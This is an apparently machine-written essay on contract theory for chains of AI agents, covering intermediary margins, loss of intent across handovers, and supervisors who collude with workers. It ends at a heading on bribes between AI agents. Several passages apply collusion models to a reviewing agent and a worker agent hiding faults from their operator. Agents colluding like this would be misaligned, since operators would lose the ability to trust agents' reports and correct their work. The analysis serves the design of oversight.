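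The intermediary and the worker now each want to keep part of the difference between the customer's price and the cost of the work. The resulting loss is called double marginalization, which the economist Joseph Spengler described in 1950 for a manufacturer that sells through a retailer. Each firm adds a margin without regard to the other's, so the retail price is too high and customers buy less than they would if one firm owned both businesses.

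### Sharing revenue with a platform

*Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who cannot reach workers directly. She offers an intermediary a share of the revenue, and the intermediary recruits a worker in whatever way earns it the most. Platforms such as Upwork do not disclose the details of their rankings, so the model treats the recruitment process as the hidden action, instead of the miner's effort. The workers do not shirk. Each has a private cost of doing the task, and any worker who takes the job produces results with known probabilities.

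In the paper's main example, the task succeeds half the time and a success is worth 4, so an attempt is worth 2 on average. There are two workers, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other's.

If the principal splits the revenue equally, the intermediary can expect 1 from each hire. With only one worker, it would offer a price $p$, which the worker would accept with probability $p$, and the intermediary's expected profit of $(1-p)p$ would be highest at a price of ½. With two workers, its best method is an auction with the same upper limit. It hires the cheaper worker if that worker's cost is below ½, and pays either the other worker's cost or ½, whichever is lower. If both costs are above ½, which happens one time in four, it hires nobody, even though the task is worth far more than it would cost.

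For any share $\alpha$, the intermediary's limit is $\alpha$. At least one worker has a cost below that with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^2$, so the principal expects

$$2(1-\alpha)\left[1-(1-\alpha)^2\right].$$

This is highest at $\alpha = 1-1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.42, where she earns about 0.77. The task then goes undone a third of the time.

If the principal had direct access to the workers, she would run the auction herself. She would always hire the cheaper one, because even a worker with a cost of 1 is worth hiring. She would pay the other worker's cost, which averages 2/3, and keep 4/3 on average. If she also knew the workers' costs, she would pay the cheaper worker exactly its cost, which averages 1/3, and keep 5/3 on average.

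The intermediary earns about 0.31 in this example. Compared with direct access, the principal loses 0.56 and the workers together lose 0.21. More than half of their combined loss is the value of tasks that no one does, so nobody receives it.

A simple revenue share is the best contract here, although the principal in the last section could often do better with a more complicated one. When all the workers would produce the same distribution of results, the intermediary cares only about its expected payment for a completed task, so a revenue share with the same expected payment can replace any more complicated contract. This argument fails if the workers differ in the results they produce, because the form of the contract then affects which worker the intermediary prefers.

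The model also assumes that the principal sets the terms. Bai and colleagues defend this by pointing to competition between platforms. When Amazon's Mechanical Turk raised its commission to 20% in 2015, many customers moved to a rival, Prolific. Buyers of AI services, however, more often face a published price list. An intermediary that could set the terms and knew what the task was worth to the principal would charge her its full value.

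### More workers, smaller loss

With $n$ workers instead of two, the principal's best share satisfies $1-\alpha = (n+1)^{-1/n}$, and the results in the same example are as follows.

| Workers | Share offered to the intermediary | Principal's payoff | With direct access | With full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.77 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 21% | 1.43 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
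| 100 | 4.5% | 1.89 | 1.98 | 1.99 |

With many workers, at least one almost certainly has a very low cost. A small share is then enough to make the intermediary hire, and the auction leaves the winner little rent.

Bai and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their main condition is that the distribution of workers' contributions, meaning each worker's value minus its cost, has a hazard rate that never falls. Very large contributions must therefore become rare quickly enough, as they do in uniform and exponential distributions. Under this condition, direct access is worth at most 3.03 times as much to the principal as the intermediary is, and the exact worst case is at least 2.72. Full information is worth at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much as the intermediary. Both ratios tend to 1 as the number of workers grows. Under a weaker condition, the worst case grows with the logarithm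 of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible contributions. Without any condition, it has no limit.

The example of a single worker whose contribution is exponentially distributed with mean 1 shows where the powers of $e$ come from. A fully informed principal would collect the whole contribution, which averages 1. Without that information, she would do best to insist on keeping 1, and the worker would accept only if the contribution exceeded 1, which has probability $1/e$. With an intermediary, she and the intermediary each do best to take 1, so the task gets done only if the contribution exceeds 2, which has probability $1/e^2$.

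The principal has to know how many workers there are. Suppose the intermediary advertises a hundred workers and she offers a share of 4.5%, but only one is available. She earns 0.09 instead of 0.50, a loss of more than four-fifths. If she makes the opposite mistake and offers 50% when there are a hundred workers, she earns 1.00 instead of 1.89, a loss of a little under half. Bai and colleagues find that, under the hazard-rate condition, planning for the smallest plausible number gives the best guarantee. If the number could be anything from one to infinity, no share guarantees her a fixed fraction of what she would earn with direct access.

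The result also depends on the workers' costs being independent, which is doubtful for AI agents. Copies of one model running on similar hardware probably have nearly the same cost. In the extreme case, two or more workers share a single cost drawn from between 0 and 1. Competition forces them to work at cost, so they earn no rent, but nobody outside knows that cost in advance. The principal earns 1 through the intermediary and would earn 1.5 with direct access, however many workers share the cost.

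### Longer chains

Bai and colleagues leave chains with several intermediaries to later research, but a simpler example is easy to solve. The task is worth 1 to the principal. One worker can do it, at a private cost equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the next and pays only if the worker completes the task.

Without an intermediary, the principal offers $p$, the worker accepts with probability $p$, and the principal earns $(1-p)p$ on average. Her best offer is ½, which gives her an average of ¼.

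If the principal instead promises $P$ to an intermediary, the intermediary expects to earn $(P-p)p$ by offering the worker $p$, so it offers $P/2$. The principal then expects $(1-P)P/2$. This is half of what she would expect from offering $P$ to the worker directly, so it peaks at the same $P$. She still offers ½, but the intermediary offers the worker only ¼. The same reasoning applies to every further intermediary.

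| Intermediaries | Offer to the worker | Chance the task gets done | Principal earns | Intermediaries earn | Worker earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 3/64 | 1/128 |

With $k$ intermediaries, the chance that the task gets done is $(1/2)^{k+1}$, and the principal's expected payoff is half of that. Her best offer is always ½, so she can choose it without knowing the length of the chain. But she also can't infer the length from the terms she agrees to, and notices only that the task gets done less often when the chain is longer.

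The exact halving comes from the uniform distribution. If the worker's cost were below $p$ with probability $p^2$, so that low costs were rarer, each intermediary would cut the chance to about 44% of what it was. If that probability were $\sqrt p$, each would cut the chance to about 58% of what it was.

*Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1995) reaches a similar conclusion about hierarchies inside firms. Private information makes a hierarchy costly to run, and the cost grows with the distance between the person who has the information and the person who decides. Production is inefficient even though everyone in the model behaves rationally. McAfee and McMillan add that hierarchies need rents to function, so a firm with a long hierarchy may not survive in a competitive industry. In the example, the principal is left with 0.125 if there is one intermediary and 0.0625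 if there are two, so if finding a customer for the finished work costs her 0.1, she can afford one intermediary but not two.

### Losing the meaning of a task

A long chain can also fail when nobody in it takes a margin. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, assume that each handover between AI agents loses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of what the principal intended. After $k$ handovers, the fraction lost is

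$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 3%, this comes to about 14% after five handovers and 26% after ten. The 3% is an illustration. Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has measured how such losses compound in real chains.

Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, traces the idea to a 1967 model by Oliver Williamson, in which a firm loses a fixed proportion of its output at each layer of management. Psychological experiments motivated Williamson's model. In them, people passed a message along a line, and it lost information even though each person felt sure they had passed on everything important.

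With these numbers, the two kinds of loss differ greatly in size. If each handover loses 3% of the principal's intent, it would take 23 handovers to lose half of it, whereas a single intermediary in the pricing example halves the chance that the task gets done. They also need different remedies. Clearer instructions, or letting the last agent read the original request, would reduce the loss of intent but would not change what an intermediary offers a worker. Better payment terms would not help an agent that has misunderstood the task.

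The formula also assumes that every handover loses the same fraction, whatever happened before. Later losses could instead be smaller or larger. If every agent runs on the same model and tends to drop the same kind of detail, most of the damage may happen at the first handover. But an early misunderstanding may lead to much larger ones later.

### Four ways to change the deal

The loss in the pricing example occurs because the intermediary receives a fixed amount on completion and keeps whatever it doesn't pay the worker. The principal may be able to change these terms.

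**The principal observes the worker's price.** Suppose she repays the intermediary whatever it paid the worker, plus 1% of the task's value minus that payment. If the intermediary offers the worker $p$, its expected profit is $0.01(1-p)p$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. The task gets done half the time, as it would with direct access, and the principal earns 0.2475 instead of 0.125. The percentage can be as small as she likes because the intermediary in this example has no costs of its own.

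In a chain with two intermediaries, the principal needs to observe payments further down the chain. If she observes only what the first intermediary pays the second, this arrangement removes only one of the two margins. The first intermediary acts as the principal would, but the second still keeps half of what it receives. The task gets done a quarter of the time, and the principal earns just under 1/8.

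**The principal sells the project for an upfront fee.** The intermediary pays her ¼ before it approaches the worker, and receives the full value of 1 if the task gets done. It faces the same choice the principal would face with direct access, so it offers the worker ½. Half the time the worker declines and the intermediary loses its ¼. The other half, it receives 1, pays the worker ½, and gains ¼ after the fee. On average it breaks even, and the principal earns ¼ without observing anything. The first intermediary in a longer chain can sell the project to the next on the same terms, so the number of intermediaries no longer matters.

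Limited liability rules out such a fee, as it did in the last section. Risk aversion causes a similar difficulty. A risk-averse intermediary would pay less than ¼, because a fee of ¼ would leave it with an even chance of gaining or losing ¼.

**The principal takes a partial deposit.** Suppose the intermediary can afford to lose at most 1/16. The principal promises it 1/2 on completion, as before, and asks for 1/16 in advance. The intermediary accepts because the deposit equals its expected profit. The principal now earns 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16, halfway between 1/8 and the 1/4 she would earn with direct access. The task is no more likely to get done, because the intermediary still offers the worker 1/4. With a deposit larger than 1/16, the principal can also raise the payment on completion, which leads the intermediary to offer the worker more.

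The fee works only if the principal signs the contract with the intermediary before the intermediary talks to the worker. If the intermediary can line up a worker first, it will pay the fee only when it has one, so the fee simply reduces the payment on completion. A fee of ¼ and a payment of 1 then amount to a promise of ¾. The intermediary offers the worker half of that, and the principal earns 3/32. She does best by setting the payment ½ above the fee, which brings her back to 1/8.

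An intermediary that already knows the worker's cost can pay exactly that amount, so the worker earns no rent and only one margin remains. The principal offers ½, the task gets done whenever the cost is below ½, and she earns ¼. A company that runs its own sub-agents and knows what they cost is in this position. The double margin therefore arises mainly when the intermediary buys from someone else and has to guess their costs.

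### A manager with private costs

The intermediary in these examples does no work itself and has no private information, so a single change to the deal was enough. In *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995) consider a manager who also does part of the job, at a cost that only he knows. They find conditions under which the principal loses nothing by letting the manager contract with the other worker, and show that these conditions are generally necessary.

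Mookherjee sets out the conditions. The principal must contract with the manager before the manager communicates with the worker. She must observe total revenue and either what the manager pays the worker or what the manager himself contributes. The manager must be indifferent to risk and able to bear losses.

One contract that works pays the manager a fixed amount plus a fraction $\gamma$ of the revenue minus his payments to the worker. The manager reports his cost before work starts, and both the fixed amount and the fraction depend on the report. If $\theta$ is his cost per unit of work, and $F$ and $f$ are the cumulative distribution and density of such costs, the fraction is

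$$\gamma = \left[1+\frac{F(\theta)}{\theta f(\theta)}\right]^{-1}.$$

When costs are uniform between 0 and 1, $F(\theta)$ is $\theta$ and $f(\theta)$ is 1, so $\gamma$ is always ½.

A manager whose cost is 0.2 per unit shows why he should bear half of what he pays the worker. Each unit he does costs the principal more than 0.2, because the more work she assigns to a manager with that cost, the more a lower-cost manager could earn by claiming to have it. With uniformly distributed costs, this extra amount equals the cost itself, so the principal should count his work at 0.4 per unit. The contract makes him count it the same way, because he bears the full 0.2 when he does a unit himself but would bear only 0.2 if he paid the worker 0.4. Without this correction, he would do too much of the work himself and pass on too little.

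If the job requires equal amounts of work from both, he has no such choice to make, but he expands the operation further than the principal wants because he counts his own work at 0.2 per unit when she would count it at 0.4. Mookherjee suggests this may help explain why managers like to build empires.

The conditions are hard to meet. A manager with limited liability collects one rent on his own information and another on what he learns about the worker's cost, which Mookherjee calls the central point of McAfee and McMillan's argument. He thinks the favourable result fits, if anything, large contractors in defence or health care, which have ample funds and ready access to capital. By the same reasoning, it might fit a large AI provider that hires smaller ones, but not a start-up reselling other companies' agents. Under the half share, the manager also loses only 50 cents for each extra dollar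 he pays the worker, so the two of them gain if he overpays and the worker secretly returns the money. The next section examines such side deals.

### A manager who reports only the net result

A principal may see only one figure, the team's earnings minus what the manager paid its members. *Continuous-time incentives in hierarchies* (Hubert, 2020) analyses this case, building on a 2015 model by Jaeyoung Sung. In Hubert's model, the workers' efforts are hidden, their results are noisy, and the workers and the manager are all risk-averse.

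The manager's pay depends on the net figure, so he uses the workers' contracts to keep that figure steady. If a worker receives 60% of any rise or fall in its output, the other 40% shows up in the net figure, and raising the worker's share to 90% cuts that to 10%. The manager therefore gives the workers steeper incentives than the principal would choose, which moves risk from him to them. The principal responds by tying the manager's pay less closely to the results, and the manager then works less.

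Hubert's main finding is that the principal can learn more from the single figure if she sees it continuously, because its fluctuations partly reveal how much risk the manager has passed down. The best contract therefore depends on the variability of the reported results as well as their level. It compensates the manager for some of the variability, so he has less reason to push risk onto the workers. In Hubert's simulations, such contracts increase the manager's effort and reduce the workers' excess incentives, although the principal's gain per worker is small in large teams.

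A slightly fuller report helps the principal much more. If the manager reports total output and total pay separately, and the workers are alike, the principal can do as well as if she contracted with every worker directly. She can also get as close as she likes to that outcome if the manager reports his own output separately. The profit-sharing contract above likewise requires the manager's total payments but not the terms of each contract. A company that hires a chain of AI agents might therefore get much of what it needs from one more line on the bill showing how much of the price went to subcontractors, provided the figure is true.

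Hubert also solves a hierarchy with another layer of managers, using the same method with one more optimization problem for each layer. But any layer that reports only its net result hides the risk-shifting below it from the layer above.

### Limiting what the intermediary may offer

Instead of adjusting the intermediary's pay, a principal can restrict the contracts it may offer. In the pricing example, she could require the intermediary to offer the worker either ½ or nothing, and promise the intermediary slightly more than ½ on completion. The intermediary would then offer ½, and the principal would earn almost ¼.

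In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) work out how much such rules can achieve in general. In their model, the principal cannot communicate with the worker. She gives the intermediary a list of permitted menus, each a set of contracts from which the worker may choose. The intermediary, which has its own private information, picks a menu and shows it to the worker, who takes one of the contracts or walks away.

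The intermediary's choice of menu can reveal what it knows. Under a central arrangement, the worker would report its cost to the principal without knowing the intermediary's information, so honesty would only have to be its best choice on average. Here the worker sees the menu before choosing a contract, so the intended contract has to be its best choice whatever the intermediary's information is. Thereze and Vaidya prove that this stricter requirement is the only disadvantage of delegating. By restricting which menus the intermediary can offer, the principal can achieve any outcome that satisfies the requirement and that the intermediary is willing to go along with.

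How much the requirement matters depends on the situation. In one application, a company's purchasing division knows how useful some goods would be but wants to spend too much. The company does best by letting the division choose freely up to a cap, and under further conditions it needs only to set a maximum price for each quantity. In another, a manufacturer sells through a dealer who could keep the product for himself. By tying the resale price to the wholesale price and offering to buy back unsold goods, the manufacturer can earn as much as it would from the best possible auction between the dealer and the final customer.

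Sometimes the loss is unavoidable. Suppose two people jointly own a business, and it should go to whichever of them values it more. A mediator who hears from both can arrange this without outside money if their shares are similar enough. If one partner has to make the offer to the other, no restriction on the offers can guarantee that outcome, whatever their shares.

Restricting menus is therefore an alternative to sharing profits, but it still requires the principal to observe something. Thereze and Vaidya assume that she can see the contract between the intermediary and the worker and enforce her rules about it. When an orchestrating agent buys help from an outside service, its operator can check the price in the payment record but may be unable to detect a private rebate.

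### Intermediaries that earn their margin

So far the intermediary has only been an obstacle because we compared it with a principal who could do its job at no cost, which she usually can't. Hubert finds that a manager becomes worth having once he makes the workers sufficiently more productive. An intermediary that only knows the workers' costs can also be worth its margin, depending on how the tasks fit together.

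Mookherjee reports that a well-informed intermediary tends to help when the workers' contributions complement each other, and to hurt when one worker can replace the other. The pricing example shows both effects. Suppose two workers have independent costs between 0 and 1, and the finished project is again worth 1. The intermediary knows both costs and pays each worker exactly its cost.

| | Principal contracts with both workers | Principal contracts with an informed intermediary |
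|---|---|---|
| The project needs both workers | 0.042 | 0.074 |
| Either worker is enough | 0.417 | 0.385 |

When the project needs both workers, each one that exaggerates its cost makes the project less likely to go ahead and ignores the resulting loss to the other. An intermediary takes both losses into account, so it asks for less in total than the two workers would separately. When either worker alone is enough, a principal that hires directly gains from their competition, but an intermediary would keep that gain.

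Delegation may also make simple contracts more flexible. *Contract Complexity, Incentives and the Value of Delegation* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1997) shows that a manager who arranges the other contracts can adapt them to information that he could not fully convey to the principal. This flexibility is sometimes worth more than the control the principal loses.

An intermediary can also help when workers cannot see each other's contracts, since each may then doubt that the others have enough reason to work. Buffa, Liu and White find that effort can rise if one member of the team, the leader, sets everyone's bonuses, because the leader knows what the others are paid. The drawback is that the leader takes too much of the bonus money for himself.

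## A supervisor that can collude with the worker

A principal who cannot watch the work may hire a supervisor, who does none of the work but observes the worker and reports back to her. In the login-code example, the developer could have a second agent check whether the sub-agent ran all the tests. But if the report affects what the worker earns, the worker may offer the supervisor something in return for a better report. Economists call such a hidden agreement at the principal's expense a side contract.

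### The engineer and the faulty pieces

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) illustrates the problem with a worker who makes pieces, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. An engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. He can report fewer than he found, but not more, because the worker could challenge made-up faults.

Suppose all three sign their contracts at the same time, everyone sees all the terms, and no one makes secret payments. The principal then pays the engineer a flat wage, whatever he reports. He gains nothing by lying, and because his pay carries no risk, it can be the lowest he would accept. She pays the worker less for each reported fault, just as she would if she had inspected the sample herself.

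Now suppose the engineer is a contractor who hires the worker later, on terms the principal does not control. The principal can influence the worker only through what she pays the engineer, say 100 minus 5 for each reported fault. If the worker is careless and the sample has four faults, an honest report earns the pair 80 and a clean report earns them 100, so they agree on a clean report and share the extra 20. The worker then has no reason to take care, because the report will be clean whatever the quality of the work. A larger deduction would not help, and a bonus for reported faults would give the pair a reason to produce more of them. The principal learns nothing from the engineer and does better without him.

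Tirole shows that the result is the same if the principal pays the supervisor and the worker directly but cannot see transfers between them. So in this example the supervisor goes from very useful to worthless, although he sees just as much as before.

There is an exception when the outcome captures everything the principal cares about and the supervisor doesn't mind risk. She can then let him keep the whole value of the output in return for a fixed sum. That makes him want good work as much as she would, so he and the worker have nothing to hide from her. This is the upfront fee from the last section, and it has the same limits. It is also impossible in the factory, where the principal sees only the delivery. If she sees an outcome that depends on quality but doesn't capture everything she cares about, she can tie the supervisor's pay to it, and he keeps some of the value.

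Supervisors and workers who collude seldom exchange money, because payments leave evidence. They trade favours instead. Workers can refrain from striking to help their foreman, and a defence contractor can later hire the official who dealt with it. These deals usually hold because the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, and either can stop returning favours if the other cheats. The worker also knows how hard he worked, so he can tell whether the supervisor kept the deal, while the principal can hardly tell whether the supervisor was loyal to her.

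Tirole uses this to explain several common practices in organizations. They move supervisors around, hire outside consultants, and keep journal referees anonymous, all of which shorten the relationship between supervisors and the people they judge. They also give supervisors a fixed pot of rewards to divide, so that one worker's gain is another's loss, and they replace supervisors' judgement with rules. Tirole admits that his evidence is mostly casual. The best of it comes from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and were a poor source of information about their own shops.

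### The price of an honest report

Tirole's published article of 1986 contains the formal model on which most later work builds. The worker's output is the sum of his productivity, which is high or low, and his effort. He knows his productivity, but the principal sees only the output. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the worker's productivity and sometimes finds nothing. He can hide proof but not forge it. This gives four states:

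| State | Worker's productivity | What the supervisor has | Does the worker want it hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Proof | No, it excuses his low output |
| 2 | Low | Nothing | |
| 3 | High | Nothing | |
| 4 | High | Proof | Yes |

A highly productive worker can match a less productive one with less effort, so he earns a rent as long as the principal doesn't know his productivity. In state 4 the supervisor could end that rent by showing his proof. If he hides it, the principal thinks he found nothing, as in state 3. To prevent this, she has to leave the pair at least as well off when the supervisor shows the proof:

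$$S_4 + W_4 - g(e_4) \;\ge\; S_3 + W_3 - g(e_3).$$

Here $S$ is the supervisor's pay, $W$ the worker's pay, and $g(e)$ the cost of the worker's effort. A contract is collusion-proof if it leaves the supervisor and worker no profitable side deal. In this model the principal loses nothing by offering only such contracts, because she could write the payments from any side deal into the contract herself.

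The supervisor in the 1986 model is risk-averse, so a flat wage would be the cheapest way to employ him. Under the constraint, the principal must pay him more in state 4 than in state 3, and she has to compensate him for the resulting uncertainty.

*Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) sets out a simpler version that Tirole published in 1992. In this version, everyone is risk-neutral, no payment can be negative, and only a fraction $k$ of a bribe reaches the supervisor. The rest is lost, perhaps because the worker gives up more to do a favour than the supervisor gains from it.

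Suppose a task is worth 20 to the principal and costs the worker either 4 or 10, with equal chances. Without a supervisor, the principal offers 10, which the worker always accepts, and keeps 10. An offer of 4 would leave her 16, but the worker would accept it only half the time. When the cost is low, a supervisor finds proof of it half the time, so he has proof in a quarter of all cases. When he shows it to her, she can pay the worker 4 instead of 10.

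The worker would give up to 6 to keep the proof hidden. If half of any bribe is lost, at most 3 reaches the supervisor, so the principal has to pay him 3 for each proof.

| Supervisor | Reward per proof | Principal's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.00 |
| Never takes bribes | 0 | 8.50 |
| Takes bribes, half of which are lost | 3 | 9.25 |
| Takes bribes, which arrive whole | 6 | 10.00 |

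In general, the principal's expected saving is the probability of proof times $(1-k)$ times the difference in the worker's costs. She gains less from having a supervisor when the supervisor and worker can transfer favours more efficiently.

The supervisor in this example needs no salary. Suppose instead that he requires 1 on average and signs up before he knows whether he will find proof. The principal can then pay him a fixed 0.25 plus 3 for each proof, which averages 1. Her total cost is 9.50, the same as if he were incorruptible and received a flat wage of 1. So if a supervisor doesn't mind risk and needs a salary anyway, the principal can turn part of that salary into rewards and deter bribery at no extra cost.

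### Evidence about effort

The reward in this example costs money because proof of a low cost keeps turning up. The worker did not choose his cost, so he cannot change it to avoid being caught. A worker can choose his effort, however, so if he expects to be caught slacking, he can decide to work.

*On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that collusion does not raise the principal's cost if the supervisor monitors effort and his evidence is hard, like the proof in Tirole's model. Kessler concludes that monitoring what an agent does is strictly better than auditing what it privately knows.

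The gold mine from the opening section shows how this can work. The owner had to offer a bonus of 30 for a good find, which cost her 20 on average. Suppose that when the miner slacks, a supervisor finds proof half the time, and that the miner then loses his bonus. A bonus of $w$ makes him work if

$$\tfrac{2}{3}w - 10 \;\ge\; \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\,w,$$

that is, if $w \ge 20$. The average payment falls to 13.3. A miner caught slacking would offer at most his bonus of 20 to hide the proof, so the owner promises the supervisor slightly more than 20 for it. The miner then works, there is nothing to prove, and she never has to pay the reward.

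This reward fails if the supervisor and the miner can make their deal before the work starts. They could plan for the miner to slack and then split the reward. Removing the reward doesn't help, because they could then agree to hide any proof. If no part of a bribe is lost when it is paid, they jointly prefer hard work only if $\tfrac23 w - 10 \ge \tfrac13 w$, so the bonus must again be at least 30, the same as without a supervisor. Tirole's engineer was worthless for the same reason, even though he could not invent faults.

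Proof of *hard work* is more robust. Suppose that when the miner works, the supervisor can prove it half the time, and the owner pays the miner 20 for each proof and nothing otherwise. A miner who works expects 10, which equals his cost, so he keeps no rent. If he slacks, no bribe can create a proof, no matter when he and the supervisor make their deal. The supervisor could still threaten to withhold a genuine proof unless the miner shares the money. Paying the supervisor a small amount for each proof he shows makes that threat hard to believe, since he would lose the payment by carrying it out.

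Kessler's *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (2000) shows that the principal gains from both more frequent and more accurate checks if the supervisor can falsify evidence. If the evidence is hard, meaning that the supervisor cannot falsify it, the frequency of checks makes no difference, and a few accurate checks are enough.

A worker may also pay the supervisor not to look in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's 1986 model and find that the principal can ignore it when supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up. (A supervisor may fail to look even without a bribe, which is the subject of the next section.)

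### Reports that anyone could make up

Much of what supervisors report is soft information. Baliga takes an example from Melville Dalton's 1959 study of a factory. The solution in a series of vats was about three times as strong as it should have been, yet the chemists who sampled it every day reported that it met the laboratory's ideal.

In the example with costs of 4 and 10, soft information breaks the reward scheme at once. A supervisor who receives 3 for every report of a low cost will always report one. Baliga's remedy is to ask the worker as well, since he knows what the supervisor has found. The payments depend on both answers:

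| Both say | Worker receives, if he does the task | Supervisor receives |
|---|---|---|
| "The supervisor found a low cost" | 4 | 3 |
| "The supervisor found nothing" | 10 | 0 |
| They disagree | 0 | 0 |

If the supervisor found a low cost but both agree to say he found nothing, the worker gains 6 and the supervisor loses 3. Half of any bribe is lost, so the worker would have to pay his whole gain of 6 to make up the supervisor's loss. If the supervisor found nothing but both report a low cost, the supervisor gains 3 and the worker loses 6, so the supervisor cannot compensate the worker. Neither deal is worthwhile, and the principal's average cost is 9.25, the same as with hard information.

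Honesty is an equilibrium here, but not the only one. If the worker always answers "nothing", the supervisor earns zero whether he agrees or disagrees, so he may as well agree. The principal then pays 10 every time. The worker prefers this outcome, so no side deal would move the pair away from it. The scheme therefore works only if the two expect each other to be honest. It also saves nothing if bribes reach the recipient in full.

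In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) attribute the friction in collusion to the supervisor's ignorance, rather than assuming that part of a bribe is lost. The supervisor gets a signal about the worker's cost but doesn't know the cost itself, so when he proposes a side deal he is in the position of a buyer who doesn't know the seller's cost. A generous deal gives too much away, while a tough one sometimes leads to a joint report that isn't the best for the pair. The principal benefits from these failures, so the supervisor is worth having as long as he remains uncertain about the cost, even though his information is soft.

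They also find that the principal does equally well whether she contracts with both parties or only with the supervisor, who then hires the worker. Contracting with the worker directly lets her improve what he gets if he turns down the side deal, but she would not want to do so. The supervisor would have to offer him more, and would then have less reason to distort the deal to hold down the worker's share, so the two would collude more efficiently. When the supervisor contracts with the worker alone, a risk-neutral supervisor hires him on the terms the principal would have chosen had she seen the signal herself. If the supervisor is risk-averse, the principal has to pay him for bearing the risk, and some of this benefit is lost.

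Unlike the benchmark from the opening section, this equivalence assumes that the supervisor and worker can collude. It also depends on details of the model. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues assume two possible costs and two possible signals, and report that Gorkem Celik found direct contracting strictly better when the supervisor's information has a different form. Asseyer (2020) reports in *Collusion and delegation under information control* that later work by Mookherjee and colleagues also finds delegation strictly worse if the supervisor and worker can make their deal before accepting the principal's contract.

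Soft reports about effort are harder to use than soft reports about costs. Angelucci and Russo (2012) study a supervisor who can collude with the worker or extort money from him by threatening a bad report (*Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*). If the two can make deals only after the work is over, the supervisor is useless to the principal, because the effort can no longer change and the supervisor picks whichever report brings in the most money.

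If the supervisor and the worker can also make deals before the work starts, the supervisor becomes useful. The principal can see whether the project succeeds, and she rewards both of them for success. The supervisor then wants the worker to make an effort, so he promises in advance not to extort money from him, since a worker who expects extortion has little reason to try. Angelucci and Russo therefore advise appointing the supervisor before the work begins. Unlike Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, they find that the principal should not leave the worker's pay to the supervisor. If the supervisor receives all the money, he will make whichever report pays best, and the principal loses his information.

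### When the next worker is the supervisor

In many chains, the party that has to use a piece of work is best placed to judge it. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) describes an architect and a builder. The builder can tell from the blueprint whether the architect worked hard, but nobody can see how hard the builder works. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds. A coding agent that follows another agent's plan is in a position similar to the builder's.

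The principal could ask the builder to report on the architect. She would then pay the architect only if the report is good and the project succeeds. But the builder's pay doesn't depend on his report, so a lazy architect can bribe him. If the principal ties the builder's pay to the report, she gives him a reason to lie.

Baliga and Sjöström find that the principal can do without reports by choosing the right person as general contractor, who receives all the money and pays the other. Sometimes this is the builder, who can pay the architect according to the quality of the blueprint. This works best when the architect will work hard for little pay. If he needs more, the builder is tempted to save money on his effort. The architect may then be the better contractor, provided that a good blueprint makes the builder's effort more productive. This gives the architect a reason to draw a good one,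 because the builder needs a smaller bonus to work hard when his effort makes more difference to success. In other cases the principal does best to pay both and let them deal with each other.

The principal can do better still by paying random wages in secret, and sometimes paying nothing. A worker who has promised a bribe can then claim that he never received the money, and the other party, expecting this, will refuse the deal. Baliga and Sjöström doubt, however, that a court could enforce random wages.

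### How much the supervisor should know

More knowledge improves a supervisor's advice, but it also makes collusion easier. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that the principal does best with a supervisor who knows something about the worker's cost but not its exact value. A supervisor who knows nothing doesn't help her. One who knows the exact cost can offer the worker just enough to cover it and keep the rest of the principal's payment, so she in effect faces a single party that knows everything, as she would without a supervisor.

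Asseyer lets the principal decide what the supervisor learns. In his example, a good costs the worker 1, 2 or 3 to produce, each equally likely. Suppose the principal values it at 2.5. Without a supervisor, she would offer 1, get the good a third of the time, and earn 0.5 on average. The largest average gain the two could share is 0.67, from producing the good whenever it costs 1 or 2. A supervisor who knew the cost and never took bribes could get her all of that gain, but one who knew the cost and colluded with the worker would leave her with no more than 0.5.

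Now suppose the supervisor can tell whether the cost is 2, but cannot tell 1 from 3. The principal lets him choose the price offered to the worker. If the worker accepts, the principal pays a total of 2, and the supervisor keeps whatever the worker doesn't receive. If the worker refuses, the supervisor pays the principal 1.

When the supervisor sees that the cost is 2, he offers 2 and keeps nothing. Otherwise he offers 1. In that case, half the time the cost is 1, the worker accepts, and the supervisor keeps 1. The other half of the time the cost is 3, the worker refuses, and the supervisor pays 1, so he breaks even on average. The principal earns 0.5 two-thirds of the time and 1 the rest of the time, which averages to the full 0.67. The supervisor and worker can't gain from a false report, because the principal pays the same total for the good whatever price the supervisor chooses.

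Asseyer gives a natural example of a supervisor with this kind of partial knowledge. A job has two parts, each of type a or type b, and the worker is good at one type. The cost is 1 plus the number of parts outside his speciality. A supervisor who sees the job but not the speciality knows that a mixed job costs 2, while any other job costs 1 or 3. The principal should therefore show the supervisor the details of the job and hide the worker's past performance. An operator could do the same with a reviewing agent by controlling what goes into its prompt.

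The scheme works only if the supervisor can afford to lose 1. In Asseyer's general model, delegating to the supervisor is best if he has a large budget or if the good is worth little to the principal. If his budget is small and the good is valuable to her, the principal should deal with both parties directly.

### What could serve as a bribe between AI agents

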